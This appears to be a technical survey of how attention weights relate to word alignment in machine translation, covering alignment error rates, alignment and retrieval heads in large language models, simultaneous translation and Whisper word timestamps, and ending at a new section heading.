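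Researchers used human word alignments to evaluate software before attention existed. Translation systems were then statistical and depended on word alignment, the set of links between the words in a sentence and the words that translate them. As Li (2022) describes in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, a program aligned the words in a large collection of translated sentences, counted how often each phrase lined up with each candidate translation, and converted the counts to probabilities. In Li's sample table, the German "Europa" becomes "Europe" with a probability of 0.887 and "European" with 0.054. The best-known aligner, GIZA++, learned from sentence pairs alone, and researchers hand-aligned a few hundred pairs in several languages to evaluate programs like it. Neural translation doesn't need an aligner, but researchers kept the test sets and the scoring method.

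### Scoring an alignment

Annotators mark a link as sure if it is clear and as possible if it is debatable, which often happens with function words that have no direct counterpart. Every sure link also counts as possible. If $A$ is the set of links that an aligner predicts, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, the alignment error rate (AER) is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

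Take the German sentence "Der Hund hat laut gebellt" and its translation "The dog barked loudly". Suppose the annotators mark four sure links and one that is only possible, between "hat" ("has") and "barked". An aligner predicts five links:

| Predicted link | Annotators' judgement | Sure match | Possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der – The | Sure | 1 | 1 |
| Hund – dog | Sure | 1 | 1 |
| gebellt – barked | Sure | 1 | 1 |
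| hat – barked | Only possible | 0 | 1 |
| gebellt – loudly | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

It misses the sure link between "laut" and "loudly". With 3 sure matches, 4 possible matches, 5 predicted links and 4 sure links, the AER is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

An aligner can reach an AER of zero without predicting any of the links marked only as "possible", so test sets with many such links favour aligners that predict few links. In the standard French-English set, 13,400 of the 17,438 links are marked only as "possible". Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, think this is the main reason GIZA++, which predicted the fewest links, did so well on that set. The Romanian-English set has no such links, so comparing error rates across language pairs makes little sense.

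Human links exist only for the reference translation, which the model might not have produced. Researchers therefore feed the model the reference one token at a time and record its attention at each step. They link each target word to the source word with the highest attention weight. This produces only one link per target word, so many studies also train a model to translate in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links. The usual method starts with the links both models produce and adds adjacent links that only one produces.

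### Recurrent models

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent model that translated English into French. The researchers thought of attention as a soft form of alignment. By Li's count, their paper uses the word "attention" three times and "alignment" more than twenty.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" presents four heatmaps of attention weights, which were judged by eye. Most of the weight lay near the diagonal because English and French have similar word order. Where the order differs, the weight moved off the diagonal. As the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", its attention jumped ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then moved back one word at a time.

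Another heatmap showed the translation of "the man" as "l'homme". A human annotator would link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme", but the model attended to both English words when it wrote "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the noun determines whether "the" becomes "le", "la", "les" or "l'". So even these early heatmaps showed links that a translator needs but a word alignment would leave out.

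In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) printed their heatmaps next to human alignments and computed alignment error rates (AER). According to Li, the paper's best model had an AER of 34 percent on German and English.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found a much larger disagreement. For recurrent models in six translation directions, they checked how often the most attended source word was the one chosen by fast-align, a statistical aligner. The two matched for 77.2 percent of words from English to German and for between 72.5 and 78.0 percent in four other directions, but for only 14.9 percent from German to English. In their German-English example, every link seemed to be off by one position, yet the translations were good in both directions.

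They knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. A recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole sentence into each position, so a model can in principle get a word's content from the position next to it. That makes the shift possible but doesn't explain why it appeared in only one direction. The comparison also used word links from the program fast-align instead of human ones, although fast-align's errors could hardly account for a gap this large.

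*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) used human word alignments for 508 German-English sentence pairs to compare two recurrent models, one of which also received its own previous attention result at each step. That model had an alignment error rate (AER) of 37 percent, compared with 60 percent for the simpler model and 31 percent for the alignment tool GIZA++. It also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85, which might suggest that better alignment means better translation.

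The results by part of speech complicate that conclusion. The table shows how much of the better model's attention fell on the source words that annotators had linked to the word the model was generating.

| Generated word | Attention on linked words (percent) |
|---|---|
| Number | 73 |
| Noun | 68 |
| Adjective | 66 |
| Verb | 49 |
| Pronoun | 45 |
| Particle | 36 |
| All words | 54 |

Measured by cross-entropy, attention disagreed with the human alignments almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately. Nouns may simply be harder to predict, so the correlations within each word class are more informative. Poor alignment hardly correlated with poor prediction among verbs, but the correlation was higher among nouns. When the model generated a verb, the attention that fell outside the aligned words went partly to adverbs and negations (16 percent)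 and to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects (9 percent each), all of which can affect the choice or form of a verb.

Ghader and Monz conclude that a model needs this extra attention to translate verbs. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't block the attention and check whether verb translation got worse. But their conclusion offers a plausible reason why earlier attempts to improve translation by training attention to follow word alignments had mixed results.

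### Why averaged transformer attention did badly

A recurrent model of this period had one set of attention weights per generated word, while a transformer has one for every cross-attention head in every layer. The obvious way to get a single alignment is to average them. Zenkel and colleagues tried this on a German-English transformer and got an AER of 66.5 percent in one direction and 57.0 percent in the other. Merging the two directions lowered the AER to 50.9 percent, still far worse than the 21.4 percent of GIZA++. In their example, most of the averaged attention went to the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence.

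*On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney, 2018) shows how this can cause trouble in practice. In its example, a customer's dictionary requires a certain Chinese word to be translated as "powerful", but the model writes "strong". To replace "strong", the software has to know which source word the model is translating. The highest averaged attention weight was on the end of the sentence, so the software couldn't apply the dictionary entry.

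Alkhouli and colleagues added an alignment head to each layer's cross-attention. A separate model, trained on links from GIZA++, predicts a source position for the next word, and the added head gives that position a weight of 1. With this head, the dictionary improved BLEU by up to 3.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary transformer. Training the transformer with the added head from scratch worked less well. They suspected that it relied too heavily on the supplied alignment, leaving the other heads useless, so they trained an ordinary transformer first and added the head afterwards.

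### Getting better alignments

Zenkel and colleagues added a single-head attention layer on top of an already trained translation model and trained the layer to make its own prediction of the next word. Unlike an ordinary decoder layer, it has no residual stream to carry information past the attention head. Its prediction therefore depends only on the weighted mixture of source vectors, so it has to attend to source words that help predict the target word. This lowered the AER from 50.9 to 27.1 percent without using human alignments or the output of a statistical aligner.

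But the layer still computes its weights before the model has received the target word. Zenkel and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights afterwards, using three steps of gradient descent to make the actual target word more probable. The AER fell to 21.2 percent, about the same as GIZA++. When they started from random weights instead of the layer's own, the AER was 61.3 percent, and different starting points led to different alignments.

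Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, found a simpler solution to the timing problem. At step $i$, the decoder receives the previous target word, $y_{i-1}$, and predicts $y_i$. Suppose two translations are identical up to that point and then continue with different words that correspond to different source words. The attention weights at step $i$ are the same for both, so they can't give the right link for each. At step $i+1$, the decoder has received $y_i$ as input, and its attention can depend on that word. Chen and colleagues therefore link $y_i$ to the source word with the highest weight one step later:

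$$\text{link}(y_i) = \arg\max_j a_{i+1,\,j}$$

Here $a$ is the average over the heads in one layer. On German and English, this reduced the AER from 28.1 to 17.9 percent without changing the model. On French and English, it fell from 16.0 to 6.6 percent.

The choice of layer matters just as much. Averaging all layers and reading the attention one step later gave an AER of 45.5 percent on German-English and 55.1 percent on French-English. This is probably because the lower layers of a decoder mostly represent the word it has just received, while the upper layers mostly represent the word it is about to produce. Reading an upper layer one step late would then link each word to the source of the next word.

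Chen and colleagues also chose the layer without using human word alignments. They trained a translation model in each direction, extracted an alignment from every layer of both, and picked the pair of layers whose alignments agreed most closely.

A developer can also train attention to match known links. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, did this with one cross-attention head. If $s_t$ is the source position linked to target position $t$ in a sentence of $m$ target tokens, the added loss is

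$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log a_{t,\,s_t}$$

The loss is zero if the head puts all its weight on the linked positions. When the model predicts alignments, it can use the whole target sentence, including later words. Training on links from the model's own attention gave an AER of 20.2 percent. Training on links from GIZA++ gave an AER of 16.0 percent, lower than that of GIZA++ itself.

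In *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020) combined this kind of training with their earlier alignment layer. They also rewarded alignments that link neighbouring words to neighbouring words, and adjusted the weights to suit the models for both translation directions at once. Their system did not use GIZA++'s output and beat GIZA++ on all three language pairs tested, with an AER of 16.3 percent on German and English.

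The table collects the German-English results, all after merging the two directions.

| Source of the links | AER (percent) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All layers and heads averaged | 50.9 | Zenkel and colleagues |
| All layers averaged, one step later | 45.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| Second-to-last layer | 28.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Added alignment layer | 27.1 | Zenkel and colleagues |
| Added alignment layer, weights adjusted to the target word | 21.2 | Zenkel and colleagues |
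| Selected layer, one step later | 17.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| Head trained on links from GIZA++ | 16.0 | Zenkel and colleagues, for Garg's model |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 to 21.4 | All three |

Preprocessing affects these numbers. Just splitting words into smaller pieces cut GIZA++'s AER in one direction from 20.9 to 18.9 percent.

### Misaligned weights can still be informative

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, investigated what the alignment errors meant. They trained a six-layer German-English transformer. In 60.6 percent of its errors, the layer that aligned best linked a target word to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker.

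These tokens work like the attention sinks in language models. The end marker had a value vector of almost zero length in every head, so a head that attended to it copied almost nothing from the German sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times from different starting values, and in one run the full stop served this purpose instead of the end marker.

Their main example contains the phrase "ladies and gentlemen". When the model predicted "gentlemen", its attention went mostly to the final tokens. To find out what the prediction depended on, they added a little random noise to the vectors of the German words and measured how much the probability of "gentlemen" varied. They then did the same with the preceding English words. The English words mattered a great deal, and a gradient test identified "ladies" as especially influential. "Gentlemen" is easy to predict from "ladies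 and" without the German, so the model had little need to copy anything from it.

Across the test set, words that depend heavily on context most often gave more than half of their attention to the final tokens. Prepositions did so 49.1 percent of the time, verbs 12.4 percent and numbers 6.8 percent. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the attention weights regulate how much the model uses the source and the translation so far, and that cross-attention is therefore well suited to explaining predictions.

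The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for this kind of model. Their tests don't fully support the second. They disturbed the whole source sentence, so their results show how much a prediction depended on the German but not which German words mattered. They also examined only one sentence in detail.

In a further test, they ignored the final tokens and took the highest weight among the remaining words. The AER fell from 47.7 to 39.3 percent, or from 29.8 to 23.5 percent when they read the attention one step later. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because they come from a single direction. The smaller weights therefore still contain some alignment information when the model puts little weight on the source words, but ignoring the final tokens corrects only a minority of the errors.

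### Why a low error rate doesn't establish faithfulness

Attention can be faithful without matching human alignments. The link from "gentlemen" to the end marker counts as an error, but it correctly indicates that the model took little from the German sentence. Similarly, a model that attends to a negation while translating a verb may be using the negation, even though no annotator would link the two words.

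Agreement with human alignments doesn't prove that attention explains the model's word choices, either. The alignment layer that Zenkel and colleagues added has a much lower AER than the original model's averaged attention, but it only produces alignment links. The original decoder produces the translation without using that layer, so the layer's weights can't explain why the model chose a word.

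The same problem affects the method of Chen and colleagues, though less obviously. The weights at step $i+1$ help to choose word $i+1$, but the method uses them to align word $i$, which the model has already received. Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that this loses information about how the source influenced the output, so they analyze the weights at step $i$ despite the higher error rate. The weights at step $i+1$ are therefore better for finding which words correspond, while those at step $i$ are a better starting point for explaining why the model produced word $i$.

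A head trained to match word alignments is no more reliable as evidence of how the model translates, because Garg's loss rewards the head for attending to the linked word whether or not the rest of the model uses what the head copies from it. Similarly, in the pronoun experiments in the previous section, most of the ordinary heads that clearly linked the German pronoun to the English one had no effect on accuracy.

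A low AER is still useful because it shows that the weights contain information about which words correspond, which makes the head or layer a reasonable candidate for an intervention. When the AER is high, the pattern of errors needs checking before anyone concludes that the attention is faulty. If the attention is always off by one position, this suggests that the analyst is reading the wrong step or that the encoder has moved information to a neighbouring position. If the attention is concentrated on the final tokens, this suggests that the model is relying on the translation so far.

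### Dedicated aligners in 2025 and 2026

Word aligners are still used, mainly to transfer annotations from a text to its translation. If part of a sentence is underlined or has an HTML tag, the corresponding words in the translation should be marked the same way. Translated training data rarely contains such markup, so developers usually align the words and copy the markup across, as Zenkel and colleagues explain.

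Newer aligners mostly compare word vectors instead of using cross-attention. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) uses the encoder of NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. It runs the original sentence and its translation through the encoder separately, then takes the dot product of each token vector in one with each token vector in the other. Softmax turns these dot products into shares, once from original to translation and once in reverse, and TransAlign links two tokens if both shares exceed 0.001.

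The table compares its AER with those of two other aligners that work similarly, AwsmAlign and AccAlign. None of the three was trained on human links for this test.

| Language paired with English | AwsmAlign | AccAlign | TransAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6.3 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Czech | 12.3 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| German | 18.6 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| Romanian | 28.9 | 20.8 | 20.6 |
| Hindi | 42.9 | 30.4 | 29.4 |
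| Japanese | 46.2 | 43.3 | 43.2 |

Across all eight language pairs, including Chinese and Swedish, TransAlign and AccAlign each had the lowest error rate on four. Even the lowest error rate for Japanese was above 43 percent, so alignment is not yet solved for every language.

Ebing and colleagues describe cross-attention as a poor source of alignments, which is true of simple averaging but not of the method Chen and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues got 17.9 percent for German, almost the same as TransAlign's 17.7, and 6.6 percent for French, slightly better than TransAlign's 6.8. But they had to train two translation models for each language pair, while TransAlign uses one existing encoder for all of them.

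AER is also an imperfect guide to which aligner works best in practice. Ebing and colleagues translated text from 28 languages and dialects into English, had another model label names and other key phrases in the translations, and used each aligner to map the labels back to the original text. With all three aligners trained on human links, TransAlign had an average F1 score of 78.3, compared with 76.8 for AccAlign and 73.8 for AwsmAlign. It did better than AccAlign even on German and Chinese, where its AER was higher. AER gives the same weight to a link between two articles as to a link between two names, but labels usually cover words that carry meaning. When Ebing and colleagues left out common function words, TransAlign had the lowest AER on six of the eight language pairs.

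Attention still has an advantage when a system must align words before the translation is finished, as in Fuxa and Macháček's live speech translation system.

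## Alignment heads in large language models, long documents and speech

Large language models now produce some of the best machine translations, but in most of them the attention between a sentence and its translation is only a block of a self-attention map. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) looked for word alignments in that block. They trained Llama 2 7B to translate German into English, gave it "Heute gehe ich in den Park" ("Today I'm going to the park") and averaged the attention over all 32 layers. The English tokens tended to attend most to the same German word, "in". They concluded that extracting alignments from a language model's attention isn't feasible, and suggested that the model gathers information at one token and makes its predictions from there.

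Their evidence is a single sentence, and an average across heads can look like this even if some heads align words correctly. Suppose nine heads always put a weight of 0.3 on "in" and none on the right word, while a tenth puts 0.9 on the right word and none on "in". The average is 0.27 for "in" and 0.09 for the right word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already described a head of the tenth kind, in layer 7 of a 40-layer model. As the model processes a French translation, this head attends to the English word whose translation should come next, moving back and forth where the word order differs. It also copies repeated random tokens, so it is an ordinary induction head as well. On balance, its output raised the score of the correct translation, though not at every word.

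### Scoring heads one at a time

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for such heads systematically. Their translation score is the share of generated tokens for which a head's strongest attention weight falls on the corresponding source token:

$$\text{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of generated tokens that have a counterpart in the source sentence, and $g_h$ is the number of those tokens for which head $h$ picks out the counterpart. If a translation has eight such tokens and the head picks out the counterpart for six of them, the head's score is 0.75.

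According to a summary of *Token Alignment Heads* on the website Paper Notes, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the correct links and kept those with a confidence above 0.9. They called a head a token alignment head if its average score exceeded 0.1. This threshold is lenient, since a head can pass it while missing almost nine tokens in ten, but it is higher than the 0.04 a head would score by picking one of 25 source tokens at random.

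Using a language model to label the links could introduce errors. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested this for a related kind of head in Qwen2.5-7B by comparing labels from GPT-4.1 with labels from a Qwen3 model. Both sets of labels gave the same top 50 heads for English, and 48 of the 50 matched for Chinese. The choice of labelling model made little difference, although both models could have made the same mistakes.

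Liu and colleagues found token alignment heads in every model they studied. According to the Paper Notes summary, these made up less than 8 percent of the heads in each model, and about 3 percent in Mistral 7B, and most were in the middle layers. The heads were mostly the same across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 heads for two language pairs usually had at least 18 in common, a Jaccard similarity (shared heads divided by distinct heads) above 0.8.

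Removing token alignment heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. The largest drop was more than 17 BLEU points. Without its top 30 alignment heads, Llama 3.1 8B copied the English source word for word instead of translating it. Scores on other multilingual tasks fell less, by up to about 10 points on commonsense and science questions and hardly at all on inference between sentences.

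Liu and colleagues also used the heads to choose training data. They scored each text by how much the model's prediction error rose when they masked the top 20 heads. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tripling the highest-scoring 1.3 percent of the multilingual data raised chrF++, a translation score based mainly on matching characters, from 43.87 to 46.68. Leaving those texts out lowered it to 41.33.

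### Separate heads for language and meaning

Translation requires writing in the right language as well as finding the corresponding words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only some of the heads that mattered most for translation attended to the source words. Others attended to markers of the task, such as the name of a language or a colon.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, separated the two requirements with activation patching. Their prompts contained no instruction, only five sentences with their translations and a sixth sentence to translate. They then damaged the examples in two ways:

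- **Wrong language:** the example translations were correct but in a mixture of other languages.
- **Wrong meaning:** the example translations were unrelated sentences in the right language.

They took each head's average output over many intact prompts, patched it into a damaged prompt and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose. They used the name "language heads" for the heads that best repaired the first kind of damage and "translation heads" for those that best repaired the second.

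In Google's Gemma 3 12B, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. The language heads and translation heads were mostly different. The lists of the top 5 percent of each type had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, so less than a quarter of each list appeared in the other.

Lasnier and colleagues then gave the model a sentence with no examples or instruction, and added the average outputs of the top 1 percent of each kind of head to the residual stream. The model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. When they added the outputs of only one kind, it translated poorly.

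The effects of ablation depended on the direction of translation. When the model translated from English, zeroing 1 percent of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence. When it translated into English, it kept writing English no matter which heads were removed, probably because English is its default, but removing the translation heads ruined the content. Removing random heads did not have these effects.

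Lasnier and colleagues looked in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters for the heads that Liu and colleagues had found, but these were not among the heads their own method identified. They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. A more specific possible explanation is that the test uses outputs averaged over many sentences. An averaged output can make the model translate, or write French, but it loses the information about which word comes next because the differences between sentences cancel out. A head that finds "Park" and writes "park" would therefore score low in this test even if the model depended on it. The two studies probably found heads that handle different parts of translation.

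Llama went back to copying the source when Liu's heads were ablated, but this doesn't prove that those heads map words between languages. Gemma also repeated much of the source when Lasnier and colleagues removed its translation heads, so we can't tell from this kind of failure what the missing heads contributed.

### Deciding when to release a translated word

A simultaneous translation system has to start before the speaker has finished, so it needs a rule for how much of its draft to release. AlignAtt, a method from 2023, uses attention to identify which word the model is translating. It releases the translation if the speaker has already finished that word, and otherwise waits. The original version used cross-attention in encoder-decoder models. Fuxa and Macháček adapted it to Gemma 4 E4B, a decoder-only language model, by recomputing the relevant part of its self-attention as described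 earlier.

Their system transcribes the speech with one model, and a second model estimates when each word ended. Every 0.85 seconds, or every 1.5 seconds in a slower setting, it does the following:

1. It updates the transcript and puts it at a known place in Gemma's prompt, followed by the translation released so far.
2. Gemma drafts up to 16 more tokens.
3. For each drafted token, the system combines the attention of eight selected heads, smooths it along the source sentence and finds the source token with the highest value.
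4. It goes through the draft from left to right and stops at the first token whose source lies past the words already spoken, with a margin of one token. It releases everything before that point, up to the last complete word.

The system uses only the attention weights within the transcript. In a sample of 78 texts, 17 percent of the attention from drafted words went to the source sentence and 81 percent went to the rest of the prompt, so a drafted word's highest weight overall would often have fallen outside the source sentence.

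Fuxa and Macháček chose the eight heads for each language pair by their translation scores, using links labelled by GPT-5-mini. The table shows the percentage of times the combined attention picked out the correct source token.

| Translation from English into | Eight selected heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.40 | 68.49 |
| Italian | 91.90 | 67.42 |
| Chinese | 93.48 | 65.79 |

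Selecting heads improved alignment by more than 20 points and made the system faster, but hardly affected translation quality. On English to German, translations made with the selected heads scored 0.879 on XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.885 for all heads. The average delay fell from 2.06 to 1.96 seconds. With computing time included, it fell by 0.18 seconds, because the system had much less attention to recompute.

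Better alignment probably adds so little because the release rule doesn't depend on the exact word. If the attention points to "the" instead of "park", that is an alignment error, but the decision is the same as long as the speaker has finished both words. The longer delay may also explain why using all heads gave slightly better translations, since the model had received more of each sentence.

The full system clearly beat the baselines supplied by the organisers of the 2026 IWSLT speech translation competition on German and Italian, but scored 4 to 5 BLEU points below the baseline on Chinese. On German, its faster setting scored 28.76 BLEU with a delay of 2.00 seconds, while the slower baseline scored 26.31 with a delay of 2.63 seconds. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much the attention rule contributed.

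Attention also can't correct a bad transcript. In the live transcript, 17.1 percent of the words at the very end were wrong, compared with 8.3 percent of those 250 milliseconds further back. Fuxa and Macháček therefore recommend withholding the last 250 milliseconds from the translation model in future.

### Copying from long documents

When a model copies from a document, the correct source token needs no label because it is identical to the generated one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* to find the heads that retrieve information from long texts. They inserted a sentence, the "needle", at a random place in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating the needle. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

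A head copies a needle token if its strongest attention weight falls on that token, inside the needle, when the model generates the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They classified a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In every model, about 3 to 6 percent of heads met this criterion, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero.

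Further training hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads. The scores of a base model and its chat or long-context version had a correlation above 0.8, so an analyst can often reuse a list of retrieval heads after fine-tuning. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, as expected, because heads are numbered arbitrarily.

Masking the top 50 retrieval heads reduced every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered it much less. As more retrieval heads were masked, the model went from giving incomplete answers, which mentioned the sandwich but not the park, to inventing fluent ones, such as going to the beach. Masking also lowered F1 on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 percent and impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to keep referring back to the question. It had little effect when the model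 answered directly from memory.

Unmasked models sometimes failed too, and their retrieval heads behaved differently depending on the error. When a model hallucinated an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it repeated the wrong part of the document, they were active but attended to the wrong place.

### Answers that aren't copies

The retrieval score works only if the text contains the answer verbatim. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) points out that many answers have to be inferred. In the paper's example, the model must infer the answer "Yuki" from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki" into the residual stream may be essential, but it gets no credit because the attended and generated tokens differ.

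Their method, LOCOS, measures what a head writes. For each position $j$, it calculates how much the head's output from that position directly raises the score of the correct answer token $y$:

$$\phi_{j} = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O) \cdot u_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the score of $y$. In one illustration, head A gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to $u_y$, so $\phi$ is about 0. Head B gives it a weight of only 0.08 but has a $\phi$ of 1.3. Head A therefore ranks higher by attention, while head B ranks higher by LOCOS. Unlike the weight multiplied by the length of the copied vector, $\phi$ also depends on that vector's direction.

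LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, a head's score at one answer token is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The final score is the average over all answer tokens. The subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's score equally wherever they read.

Gema and colleagues tested the method on six models with NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share few words with the needle. They disabled heads by replacing their queries with an average query, so the heads' attention no longer depended on the question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

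| 50 heads disabled, selected by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, from copying tests | 0.292 |
| Attention on the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Roughly half of LOCOS's advantage over the retrieval score comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, which requires only attention weights. The other half comes from measuring what the heads write. This second step helped in three of the six models and made little difference in two. In the sixth, Gemma 3 27B, the attention-only version found more damaging heads.

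It may be circular to select heads that raise the answer's score and then show that the answer suffers without them. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that contributed just as strongly to the answer, but whose contribution came mostly from text outside the needle. This had no more effect than disabling random heads. Disabling the LOCOS heads also left arithmetic and factual recall nearly intact. However, the random heads came from the whole model, while the LOCOS heads were concentrated in late layers in several models, so random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter comparison.

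The results on other tasks were mixed. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In the Gemma and OLMo models, disabling the copying heads reduced accuracy there more than disabling the LOCOS heads did. Copying and inference probably both contribute to such answers, so it makes sense to use both scores.

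The heads on a LOCOS list are also more reliable as a group than individually. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. One reason may be that LOCOS counts only what a head adds directly to the answer's score and misses effects that pass through later layers.

Part of their objection also applies to the translation score, which measures where a head attends but not whether it writes the translated word. Liu and colleagues' ablations show that their alignment heads matter as a group, but a single head with a high translation score may still contribute little.

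### Finding when a word was spoken

In speech recognition, the known correspondence is between a word and the moment when someone says it. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has an encoder that produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, and a decoder that attends to these vectors while it writes the transcript. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) bases its word timestamps on the idea that the audio frames that receive the most attention while the model writes a word probably contain that word.

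To turn attention into timestamps, the software records a cross-attention map with one row per token and one column per frame, and averages the maps of selected heads. It then uses dynamic time warping, an algorithm that finds the best path through the grid from the first token and frame to the last. The path can stay on a token while the audio advances or move on to the next token, but it can't go back. A stray peak in the attention therefore can't place a word before the one that precedes it. The version used by Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, computes the lowest cost $Q_{ij}$ of reaching token $i$ at frame $j$:

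$$Q_{ij} = \min\big(Q_{i-1,j},\; Q_{i,j-1},\; Q_{i-1,j-1}\big) - \frac{\bar{A}_{ij}}{\lVert \bar{A}_{:,j} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the averaged map and $\lVert \bar{A}_{:,j} \rVert$ is the norm of its column $j$. High attention lowers the cost, so the path follows the highest-attention cells that keep the words in order. The path then gives the start and end of each word.

Yeh and colleagues found that the choice of heads strongly affects the result. Whisper's default is a fixed set, but they chose ten heads separately for each recording, using the score

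$$s(A) = \sum_i \lVert A_{i,:} \rVert + \sum_j \lVert A_{:,j} \rVert$$

which adds up the lengths of all rows and columns of a head's map. A row with all its weight on one frame has a length of 1, while a row split evenly between two frames has a length of 0.71, so sharply focused maps score higher. They also fed the finished transcript back into Whisper one letter at a time, which produced finer maps than whole words did.

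The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for Whisper medium on TIMIT, a set of English sentences read aloud. TIMIT's word times are based on hand-labelled speech sounds. A predicted word counts as correct if it matches the true word and its end time is close enough to the true one.

| Source of the timestamps | Within 50 ms | Within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's fixed heads | 41.2 | 67.1 |
| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | 64.0 | 87.6 |
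| Ten heads per recording, letter by letter | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Best single head, chosen using the true times, letter by letter | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 91.0 | 98.0 |

The Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA) is a conventional program that uses a pronunciation dictionary to match audio to a known transcript. Some of Whisper's heads are almost as accurate, but it is difficult to find the best one without the true times. Averaging all 384 heads over the letters gave an F1 of only 42.4 at 50 milliseconds. Choosing the right head therefore matters far more here than in simultaneous translation, where pointing to a neighbouring word often makes no difference.

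The letter-by-letter maps are less useful for explaining how Whisper recognised a word. Whisper normally outputs text in pieces larger than single letters, and these maps come from a second pass after the transcript is complete. They show where the words are in the audio, but not necessarily which audio the model used when it first transcribed them.

Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, compared nine ways of timing words, each with its default settings. Whisper's attention, read with the popular tool stable-ts, was the least accurate on TIMIT. Its average error was 77.5 milliseconds, compared with 19.1 for the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA). It placed 20.6 percent of word boundaries within 20 milliseconds of the human ones, compared with 68.2 percent for MFA. Part of the error is systematic and could be corrected in software, since half of the word endings were placed at least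 51 milliseconds too early. For comparison, human transcribers of another set of English recordings differed by 26 milliseconds on average.

Attention-based timestamps can be good enough for highlighting words in a video, but not for measuring short pauses or the length of a sound. Training a model on the task works better for those measurements. Zolkepli fine-tuned a version of Whisper on 47 hours of speech with word boundaries that people had placed or corrected, and the model's average error on TIMIT was 10.5 milliseconds. Fuxa and Macháček also use a dedicated aligner to time the speaker's words and rely on attention only to link those words to the translation.

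## Captioning and visual grounding as tests of attention

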